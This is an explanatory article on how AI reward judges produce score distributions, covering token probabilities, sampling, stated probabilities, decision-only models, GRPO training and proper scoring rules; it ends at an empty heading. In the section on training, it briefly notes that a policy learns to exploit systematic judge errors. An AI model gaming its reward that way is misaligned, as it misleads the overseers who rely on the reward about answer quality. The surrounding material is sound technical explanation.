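# Score distributions instead of single scores from AI reward judges

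## What a judge's score is, and what a distribution over scores can mean

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Like a human rater, it reads a question and an answer, applies some criteria and returns a score such as 4 out of 5. A judge can also return a score distribution, which gives a probability for every score on the scale, for instance 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5. The mean of that distribution is 4.2. Whether the full distribution is more useful than its mean depends on what the probabilities describe and who will use them.

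Developers use judges to compare models, to grade text that people don't have time to read, and to provide reward for training other models. A judge that provides reward is a reward judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) treat both evaluation and reward as standard uses in *Judging with Confidence*. In some of this work, the judge marks each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026) describe the usual method in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The judge scores each criterion separately, and a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward.

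### Judges and reward models

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers and picks the better one, or sometimes can declare a tie. The pairwise verdict can depend on which answer came first, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, run the judge once in each order and average the results. If ties aren't allowed, a single number describes the pairwise distribution: the probability that the second answer is better. A pointwise distribution on a five-point scale has five probabilities, so it can take many more shapes.

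Single pointwise scores are coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had already picked a winner. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and ties were very common. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the winner a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

A reward model also scores answers, but it is a network trained on human comparisons to output one number per answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's number above the rejected one's. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes how the two kinds of judge differ in practice. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so it can serve many tasks, but its verdicts may change with the wording or by chance. A reward model learns fixed criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Most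 reward models also don't indicate how uncertain their scores are, and *RewardUQ* (2026) criticises the usual single estimate for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from limited human feedback.

### Training a model on a reward

Reinforcement learning from a reward works as a loop. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. A judge or reward model scores the answer, and an update to the policy's parameters then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The answer normally gets a single score, once it is complete. If the score is wrong in some systematic way, the policy will tend to learn to exploit the error, because an answer that fools the judge scores as high as a good one.

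Trainers therefore often charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(p/q) over answers the policy writes, where p is the policy's probability for an answer and q is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. An extra point of reward therefore multiplies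 an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 7.4 when β is 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

In experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that raising β kept the policy close to the reference but reduced exploration. The penalty also applies equally to every departure from the reference, whether or not the reward is reliable in that region. When β is zero, the objective depends only on the expected reward, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in setting up its analysis.

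*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now a common way of running the loop. Nine of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's main table use GRPO or an extension of it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward is converted to an "advantage", which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect apart from any KL penalty. Adding a point to all four rewards would not change the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a β of 0.04, and put the KL term directly in the training objective instead of subtracting it from each reward. Some later recipes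 drop the KL term, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration.

### Three things a distribution may describe

None of this machinery requires a distribution, since each answer enters the calculation as one number. When a judge does supply probabilities, they may be probabilities of quite different things. (How one gets them out of the judge, by reading its token probabilities, rerunning it or asking it to write them down, is a separate choice.)

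A distribution may describe how a judge's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting chosen by the operator that controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that temperature accounted for much of the run-to-run spread in essay scores. A narrow spread does not prove that the scores are accurate. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Individual judges gave largely consistent scores on a rerun, but the harshest and the most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Sunkavalli therefore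 cautions that averaging repeated calls makes a judge's score more precise without removing its bias.

A distribution may instead be a rater distribution, which gives the share of a population of human raters who would assign each score to an item. Li and colleagues define its pairwise form as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the second answer. They object that training a judge on majority labels necessarily discards minority views, because an 80/20 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. Small panels can get even the majority wrong. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, cite ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. In the subsets chosen for relabelling, the new majority differed from the original one for 25% of items from one source and 32% from another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge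 Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that the rating form also contributes to the recorded spread, because a rater may find several options acceptable but have to choose one.

The third possibility is that the distribution represents a belief about one true quality, with probabilities assigned to its unknown value. For example, a piece of code either passes its tests or fails them, but a judge that has not run it can only estimate the probability that it passes. *TrustJudge* (2025) interprets the probabilities behind a judge's score in roughly this way, as the model's internal assessment of the response. This interpretation assumes that there is one right score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that assumption explicitly but acknowledges that where annotators systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution over human judgments.

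An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the answer names a dose. The answer should get a 5 if the dose is right and a 1 if it is wrong. The judge cannot check the dose and gives it a 70% chance of being right. Asked for a single score at temperature zero, the judge outputs its most probable score, a 5, every time. The human raters have no medical training and score the answer on tone and clarity.

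| What the distribution describes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores over 100 runs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| The raters' scores | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 3.8 |
| The judge's belief about the dose | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 3.8 |

The last two rows share a mean, and only the last one carries any warning about a wrong dose.

Real judges show similar gaps. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of a judge's score distribution with the spread of human ratings on the same items. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation on MT-Bench was between 0.19 and 0.27, where 1 means the same ordering of items and 0 means no relation. On a second dataset, it reached 0.36 for correctness ratings and was near zero for verbosity ratings. Lyu and colleagues measured the distance between the judge's whole distribution and the human one, on a scale from 0 to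 about 0.83. An untreated seven-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.565, and their correction reduced this to 0.352. These models are old or small, but a much newer one, gpt-5.6-terra, also did poorly when Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked it directly to predict how the ChaosNLI annotators had divided. Its error was about three times what chance variation in the annotator sample would produce. A judge's spread is therefore weak evidence of human disagreement unless it has been checked against human ratings.

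### Two answers with the same mean

Suppose raters score two answers, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every rater gives A a 3, while half give B a 1 and half give it a 5. Both means are 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for A. For B it is 4 because every score lies two points from the mean, and 4 is the largest variance the scale allows.

B's spread is disagreement uncertainty, also called "aleatoric" uncertainty: the raters differ, and collecting more labels will not make them agree. Ignorance uncertainty, or "epistemic" uncertainty, is spread that arises because the judge does not know what the raters think, and more labels do reduce it. Lail distinguishes a single rater, the whole pool of raters, and our knowledge of the pool, and attributes disagreement uncertainty to the pool and ignorance uncertainty to our knowledge of it. Work on reward models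 makes much the same distinction. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) traces disagreement uncertainty to inconsistent labels and ignorance uncertainty to inputs unlike the training data.

The same reported distribution can reflect disagreement among raters or the judge's uncertainty about a score they would all agree on. Suppose a judge gives answer B a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5. It may have learned that people split evenly over answers like this, or that they always agree about such answers, without being able to tell whether they will agree on 1 or on 5. If one rater then gives B a 5, in the first case the judge should still expect the next score to be a 1 or a 5 with equal chance, while in the second it should expect a 5 from everyone.

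Lail ran a version of this test with three-sided dice whose biases Lail knew but hid from the judge, treating each roll as one rater's label. With no information about a die, the judge gave each face a probability of one third, which is also the correct forecast for a fair die. As Lail revealed more rolls, a statistical model built on the judge's predictions lowered its estimate of ignorance from 0.190 to 0.052, while its estimate of disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was not a useful measure of its ignorance. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 for dice the judge had no information about, and 14.8 for dice whose descriptions let it predict the bias almost perfectly.

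For the training algorithm, the starting presumption is that only the mean of a score distribution matters. The standard objective averages over rewards, so if A and B each earn their mean of 3, it treats them as equally good. Suppose the reward is instead one randomly drawn rating, and GRPO compares A and B in a group of two. When B draws a 1, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. When B draws a 5, the signs swap. These advantages cancel on average, but they make training noisier. In larger groups they may not cancel exactly, because B's draw also changes the standard deviation by which GRPO divides every other answer's reward.

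A human overseer has more reason to care, because everyone finds A middling while half of B's readers would put it at the bottom of the scale, which could decide whether a company is willing to ship it. The overseer may also have limited expert hours for checking the judge. Using them on B is worthwhile if the spread in the judge's scores comes from its own uncertainty, but not if the spread already reflects real disagreement among readers.

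## Four ways to obtain a distribution from a judge

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it outputs one. A judge that outputs a 4 has therefore given some probability to the other scores, and an operator who can see those probabilities can turn them into a score distribution. An operator who sees only the text can run the judge many times and count its scores, or ask it to write out a probability for each score. Some recent judges return probabilities and no text. These methods can give different distributions for the same answer, because a judge's next-token probabilities, how often it gives each score over repeated runs, and its written estimates are different quantities.

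### Token-based distributions

The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. To build a token-based distribution, the operator prompts the judge for a score, finds the position in the output where the score belongs, and keeps only the logits of the valid score tokens at that position. The probability of score k is then

p(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

where ℓ_k is the logit of the token for score k and the sum runs over all valid scores.

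Suppose the logits for the tokens 1 to 5 are −4, −3, 1, 2.8 and 2.1. Their exponentials are about 0.02, 0.05, 2.72, 16.44 and 8.17, which add up to 27.40. Dividing each by the total gives 0.1%, 0.2%, 9.9%, 60.0% and 29.8%, with a mean of 4.19. Many interfaces return log probabilities instead of logits, but the formula still works because the two differ only by a constant that cancels.

One call yields the whole distribution, and a judge that doesn't explain its score first has to generate only one token. The main practical difficulty is finding the position where the score appears and the tokens that represent it. When Wang and colleagues wanted a score without an explanation from an open-weight judge, they forced its reply to begin with a prefix such as "Rating A:" and read the next token. In other cases they looked for the format they had requested and, if it was missing, used the last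 position where score tokens held more than half of the probability. If they found no valid score, they recorded a 1, the lowest score. That default does little harm in a benchmark with few failures, but in training it would penalise an answer for the judge's formatting error.

A yes/no verdict needs a small change to the formula, because several tokens can express the same verdict ("Yes", "YES", or either with a leading space). Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict:

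p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)].

A loose matching rule will collect the wrong tokens. In the vocabulary of the open model Gemma 3, 765 tokens match a loose rule for "no", including "not" and "November". Gulati and Wunder tested the effect on three open models that judged their own solutions to maths problems. Replacing the loose rule with exact matching changed AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one) by at most 0.0011, because words like "November" get almost no probability where the verdict should appear.

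Scores of more than one digit are harder to handle because some vocabularies split 10 into "1" and "0", while others store it as a single token. If 10 is split, the probability of "1" at the first position covers both a score of 1 and a score of 10. To separate them, the operator has to append the "1" to the output and read the next position: P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1"). A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem. A similar difficulty arises when a judge scores two answers in one reply, because the second score depends on the first. The complete joint distribution requires an extra pass for every possible first score. Wang and colleagues considered this feasible for models they ran themselves but too expensive through a paid interface, so they kept only the most probable first score.

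Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits, but commercial interfaces typically report only the 20 most probable tokens, according to Gulati and Wunder. This cap had almost no effect on yes/no verdicts. It changed AUROC by less than 0.0001, and both verdicts were missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. On a longer scale, the cap can omit more of the improbable scores. This barely changes the mean, because any token outside the top 20 has a probability below 5%, and usually far below. But it can hide a small chance of a 1, which may be what an overseer is looking for.

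If the interface returns no token probabilities, the operator can ask the judge to write out its probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of current judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used this method for every text-generating judge. The same method therefore covered models with very different interfaces.

### Number preferences and crowded scales

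Part of the probability on a score token may be unrelated to the answer being judged. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick a number from 0 to 9 with equal probability and read the probabilities of the first output token. OLMo3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, put 69% on the digit 3 and 15% on 7. Its base model, which had not gone through the later stages of training, put between 6% and 14% on every digit. Changing the temperature did not remove the preferences. Models can also favor particular letters. When told to choose among servers A, B, C and D with equal probability, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked C in 70% of 1,024 calls.

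Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, use this kind of test to correct a judge. They start with 100 differently worded requests for a random integer on the judge's scale and keep the ten that the model finds least surprising as text. Averaging the model's probabilities over those ten prompts gives P_random(k), its preference for each number when there is nothing to evaluate. For a scale with K scores, the correction term is

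B(k) = log(1/K) − log P_random(k),

which is negative for numbers the model favours and positive for those it neglects. The operator adds λB(k) to each score's logit before applying the usual formula, and chooses the strength λ, between 0.1 and 1, on a set of labelled examples.

Suppose the judge with 10% on 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5 answers 4 to 40% of requests for a random number, twice the even share of 20%, and answers 3 and 5 to 20% each. With λ at 1, the correction halves the weight on 4 and leaves the weights on 3 and 5 unchanged. After rescaling, the distribution is 14%, 43% and 43%. The mean rises only from 4.2 to about 4.3, but 4 is no longer the single most likely score.

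A second version of the method puts the evaluation instructions before the random-number request, in case the preference depends on the task. Asato and colleagues tested both versions on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the models judged sentence similarity, the task-specific version raised the average rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B gained 0.005 or less. For summary coherence, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

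The method helped least with rating how helpful a chatbot's answer is, the task closest to a reward judge's work. The correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, and the judges' distributions moved further from the human labels. An older technique called contextual calibration, which measures the digit preference by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A", reached a correlation of 0.156. Correcting digit bias can make a judge with a severe preference usable, but it can't make up for a model's inability to judge quality.

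Judges also score many answers within a small part of the scale. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of the yes-probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The small differences within those bands still carried information. For Qwen2.5-7B on school-level maths problems, the probability had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the plain yes or no.

Adding more numbers to the scale doesn't necessarily spread the scores out. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale, and in 20% on a 99-point scale. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the finer scale reduced ties from 35% to 24%.

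Crowding of scores at the top of the scale is a particular problem for a reward judge, because an improving policy writes more answers that deserve the top score. If every answer in a GRPO group gets a 5, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. A token-based distribution can still separate an answer with 99% probability on 5 from one with 70%, but this is useful only if the difference reflects quality.

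### Sampled distributions

Sampling requires only the judge's text output. The operator runs the judge n times on the same answer at a temperature above zero and estimates each score's probability as the share of runs that return it. The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the true probability p, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for a score with probability 50% | 16 points | 9 points |
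| Standard error for a score with probability 10% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Chance that a score with probability 10% never appears | 35% | 4% |
| Standard error of the mean, for the 10/60/30 example | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Ten runs therefore estimate the mean fairly well but the shape of the distribution poorly. Halving any of these standard errors takes four times as many runs, so the number of runs grows quickly. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, and ran each judge 64 times per solution to match the compute used by a rival method. With nine model-written solutions to each problem, each judge needed 576 runs per problem. Even with 64 runs per solution, the standard error for a score with a probability of 50% is about 6 percentage points.

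The result also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature T replaces each token probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 changes nothing, but 0.2 turns the example's 10%, 60% and 30% into roughly 0%, 97% and 3%. An operator who samples at 0.2 would conclude that the judge is nearly certain of a 4. Settings that discard improbable tokens before each draw also remove the tails of the distribution.

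If the judge outputs a score immediately, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens discarded, the proportions of sampled scores converge on the token-based distribution. Sampling is then a slow and noisy way to get numbers that a single call could return. It becomes worthwhile when the interface doesn't return those numbers, or when the judge reasons before it scores.

### Why reasoning narrows the distribution

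Many judges write an explanation or a longer reasoning trace before giving a score. Wang and colleagues compared token-based distributions with and without a short explanation on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled as better. They rescaled every set of options to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the standard deviations.

| Judge and task | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
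|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, scoring two answers together | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, naming the better answer | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring two answers together | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better answer | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

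The explanation narrowed the distribution in every case. On the 9-point scale used for single answers, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

The reason is that each token depends on the text before it. Once the judge has written that an answer contains a serious error, a high score would contradict the explanation, so the score token gets a low value with near certainty. The judge could have overlooked the error and written a different explanation, but the probabilities at the score token reflect only the explanation it wrote. Gu and colleagues make the same point about reasoning models in general, and they switched off reasoning before reading the models' token probabilities.

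The full distribution is an average over all the traces the judge might write:

p(k) = Σ_z P(z) × p(k | z),

where z stands for a trace. Its variance is the average variance after a single trace plus the variance of the mean score between traces. A token-based distribution that follows one explanation contains only the variance left after that trace. Say that half of a judge's traces find an error and end in a 2, while the other half miss it and end in a 4. After any one trace the standard deviation is close to 0, and over all the traces it is 1.

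Sampling several reasoning traces recovers the spread that a single trace leaves out. The operator can count the final scores or, if token probabilities are available, average the token-based distributions from all the traces. Averaging is more precise for the same number of runs because it avoids the randomness of drawing the final score token. Wang and colleagues did not combine multiple reasoning runs, so their results show how much spread one explanation removes, but not how much of it sampling would restore.

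The traces have to be independent. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents a software library that can read log probabilities over a whole scale, take a weighted sum, and pool repeated runs into a mean and a variance. One of its examples generates a single list of evaluation steps and gives it to five runs of the judge at temperature zero. The variance over those runs doesn't measure how the score would change with a different list of steps, and it should be close to zero because of the temperature setting.

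A narrower distribution can be justified, because a judge that has checked a calculation has better grounds for certainty than one that has only glanced at it. Wang and colleagues found that judges using the mean score agreed with human preferences more often when they didn't explain first in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. But small judges did worse without explaining when they had to name the better answer. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for evaluation, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger judges may gain more from reasoning. Newer judges will probably still show some narrowing, because it follows from how language models generate text. Sampling more traces won't help with an error that the judge misses in every trace.

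### Stated distributions

The operator can also ask the judge to write down a probability for each score, usually in a fixed format that software can read. This works through any text interface and takes one call, plus the tokens for the numbers. The operator can choose what the distribution describes, such as the chance that a dose is correct or the share of raters who would give each score. In contrast, a token-based distribution always gives the probability that the judge itself will output each score.

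The written probabilities may not add up to 1, partly because of rounding. Five probabilities rounded to two decimals can miss 1 by up to 0.02. Li, Miao and colleagues rejected totals more than 0.025 away from 1. They also rejected any output that contained an invalid label or whose verdict was not the label with the highest probability. GPT-6 Astra passed these checks on 5,171 of 5,172 items, Claude Sonnet 5 on 5,164, and Qwen3.6 27B on 4,998, though rate limits caused some of Qwen's failures. Most of the tasks had only two or three labels, so a ten-point scale would leave more room for mistakes.

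If a judge's stated probabilities don't add up to 1, an operator can divide each one by their total. For example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, so they become 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. This assumes that the judge overstated every value by the same factor, but it may have got only one wrong. The operator can instead discard the output, which avoids that assumption but leaves the answer without a reward.

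Rounded probabilities are harder to correct. If a judge writes only multiples of 10%, it must report a 3% chance of a serious fault as either 0% or 10%. A model's bias toward certain numbers can also distort the probabilities it states, because their digits are generated tokens like any others. For example, with its reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100.

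Their experiments also give a reason to expect stated and sampled distributions to disagree. The models described the target distribution correctly in their reasoning traces but then failed to sample from it. A judge could write that a 2 and a 4 are equally likely and still return a 4 on almost every run. Such a mismatch doesn't show which distribution is better calibrated.

### Decision-only judges

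In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released JEV, a model that reads text but doesn't write any. The caller sends a document and one or more questions with their permitted answers, and JEV returns probabilities. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three question types. For a Choice question, JEV picks from a list of options. For a "Noul" question, named after the Bernoulli distribution, it returns the probability that a statement is true. For a Score question, it places the input on an ordered scale whose levels the caller describes in words. Li, Miao and colleagues note that a Score question returns a probability for each level.

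In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), JEV rated how frustrated a customer sounded on a scale of calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry. It assigned a probability of 0.66 to "frustrated" and gave an expected level of 2.34. That is consistent with numbering the levels from 0 and assigning the remaining 0.34 to "angry", since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

Similar products followed within weeks. Ollama (2026) added support for three open decision models that run on a user's own computer. *Decision-Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Decisions API from OpenAI that also returns probabilities instead of text. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a rival model. By November, *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty et al., 2026) treated decision models as their own category.

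With this interface, the operator doesn't have to search for score tokens or risk unreadable output. JEV returned a valid distribution on all 5,172 items in Li, Miao and colleagues' main test, and it costs far less than a reasoning judge. But it gives the operator no explanation to check, and its probabilities are rounded. JEV reported a confidence of exactly 1 in its verdict on 2,332 of 4,850 items. About 2% of those verdicts disagreed with the benchmark labels, though some of those labels were wrong.

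A judge's probabilities can also change with the form of the question. Li, Miao and colleagues put 48 two-way questions to JEV in Choice, Noul and Score form. The Choice and Noul probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, and the Choice and Score probabilities by 0.015. When they asked "is it A?" and "is it B?" separately, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045 on average. An operator who sets a threshold on JEV's confidence should therefore use only one question type.

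Rerunning JEV gives almost no further information, because its decision never changed in 96 repeated requests. Changing the presentation is more revealing. Swapping the order of two answers reversed the verdict on 3.7% of RewardBench pairs and on 11.1% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set that tests objective correctness. Li, Miao and colleagues average the two orders:

p(A is better) = ½ [p(first is better | A shown first) + 1 − p(first is better | B shown first)].

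If JEV gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.7. The 0.4 gap between the two readings is a sign of uncertainty that you can't see from either reading alone.

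## Proper scoring rules: grading a judge so that an honest report scores best

Suppose a judge reports a 70% chance that a rater will approve of an answer, and the rater rejects it. The report may still have been right, since it allowed a 30% chance of rejection. A scoring rule can grade many such reports by comparing each one with the rating that followed. Developers who train a judge on that grade need to choose the rule carefully, because under some rules a judge scores best by reporting a probability other than its actual estimate.

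### Why honesty can be the best policy

Weather forecasters also faced this problem. Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could end up "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyze the weather.

Scoring a judge by absolute error can reward it for overstating its certainty. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the rater approves and 0 if not, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the judge's report and the outcome. If the judge's own estimate of the chance of approval is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 when it reports 1.

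Brier squared the difference instead. If the judge's belief is q and its report is p, then

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 1. Brier's original version sums the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures and gives a range from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten rain forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

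A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Let L(P, Q) be the expected loss from reporting distribution P when the outcome follows Q. A proper rule satisfies L(Q, Q) ≤ L(P, Q) for every P and Q, and a strictly proper rule allows equality only when P = Q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the terms this way, except that it treats scores as rewards to maximize. *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* (Wilson, 2008) describes most common scores for probability forecasts as proper and contrasts them with linear scores such as the absolute difference above.

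The Brier rule is one of infinitely many proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general characterization of these rules to McCarthy in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's version rigorous. The construction starts from any convex curve, whose height at q is the expected reward of an honest forecaster with belief q. If the forecaster reports p instead, the expected reward is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p. A strictly convex curve lies above that line everywhere except at p, so a forecaster whose belief differs from p would expect to earn more by reporting that belief. For the Brier rule, the curve is −q(1 − q), and the gap between the curve and the line is (p − q)².

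### Rules for ratings on a scale

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 reports five probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the rating that occurred. The expected loss from reporting P when the belief is Q exceeds that of an honest report by the KL divergence between the two, so this rule is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier rule does. A judge that gave 1% to the actual rating has a loss of 4.6, one that gave it 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, and one that gave it 0% has an infinite loss. In practice, trainers cap the loss by keeping reported probabilities away from 0 and 1.

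On a five-point scale, the Brier loss is the sum of (p_k − o_k)² over the five scores, where p_k is the probability the judge gave to score k, and o_k is 1 for the rating that occurred and 0 for the others. This treats the scores as unrelated categories. If the rater gives a 1, a judge certain of a 2 and a judge certain of a 5 both get a loss of 2, though the first was nearly right. The logarithmic rule also ignores the distance between scores. Gneiting and Raftery consider sensitivity to distance particularly desirable when a forecast distribution has several peaks, as it does when raters split into camps.

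The ranked probability score takes account of distance by working with cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the probability the judge gives to a rating of k or lower. On a five-point scale,

loss = Σ (F(k) − [1 if the rating is k or lower, otherwise 0])², for k = 1 to 4.

The four terms are Brier losses for whether the rating will be 1, at most 2, at most 3, and at most 4. An honest report minimizes the expected value of every term, and therefore of their sum. The rule is strictly proper because the four cumulative probabilities determine the whole distribution, so no other report does as well. If the rater gives a 1, a judge certain of a 2 now loses 1 and a judge certain of a 5 loses 4. A developer most worried about answers that deserve a 1 can put more weight on the first term, and the rule stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive.

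Half of the raters give answer B a 1, and half give it a 5. Here are the expected losses for three reports a judge could make about it.

| Report for answer B | Ranked probability score | Brier | Logarithmic | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 20% on every score | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Certain of a 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Infinite | 4 |

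All three reports have a mean of 3, which is two points away from every rating B receives, so the squared error on the mean is 4 in each row. This rule is proper, because an honest report never scores worse than another, but it isn't strictly proper. inlabru's *Prediction scores* documentation explains that such rules depend only on a summary of the forecast, such as its mean. A developer who tests a judge only by comparing its mean score with human ratings therefore can't learn whether the rest of the distribution is accurate.

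### What a single score stands for

Most judges report one score, and the training loss determines which feature of their predicted distribution that score represents. For example, a judge might predict that 40% of raters will give an answer a 1, 15% a 2, 15% a 4 and 30% a 5.

Under squared error, the expected loss of a score r is (r − mean)² plus the variance of the ratings, so the best report is the mean, 2.8. Under absolute error, a small increase in r raises the loss for every rating at or below r and lowers it for every rating above r. The best report is the median, 2, where these effects balance. If the judge earns a reward of 1 for matching the rater exactly and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability of the score it picks, so it should report the mode, 1. The same belief can therefore lead to a poor score or a middling one, depending on how the judge is graded.

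For answer B, a report of 3 minimizes expected squared error, even though no rater gave a 3. Reports of 1 and 5 are equally good under exact match, and expected absolute error is 2 for any report from 1 to 5.

An asymmetric loss moves the best report away from the center of the distribution. If the loss per point is nine times as large for overrating an answer as for underrating it, the judge should report the tenth percentile of the ratings it expects. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) covers losses for the mean and for quantiles, and shows that each also gives a proper rule for full distributions. That rule may not be strictly proper. For instance, the exact-match reward is the same whether the judge gives a particular score a probability of 51% or 99%, because that score is the most likely one either way.

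*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends that organizers of forecasting contests either announce the loss in advance or say which summary of the forecast distribution they want, such as the mean, because it makes no sense to ask for means and then grade them by absolute error. A prompt that only asks a judge to "rate this answer from 1 to 5" does neither. If the ratings are lopsided, a judge that returns the most common score will look biased to an evaluator who compares averages.

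### Calibration and sharpness

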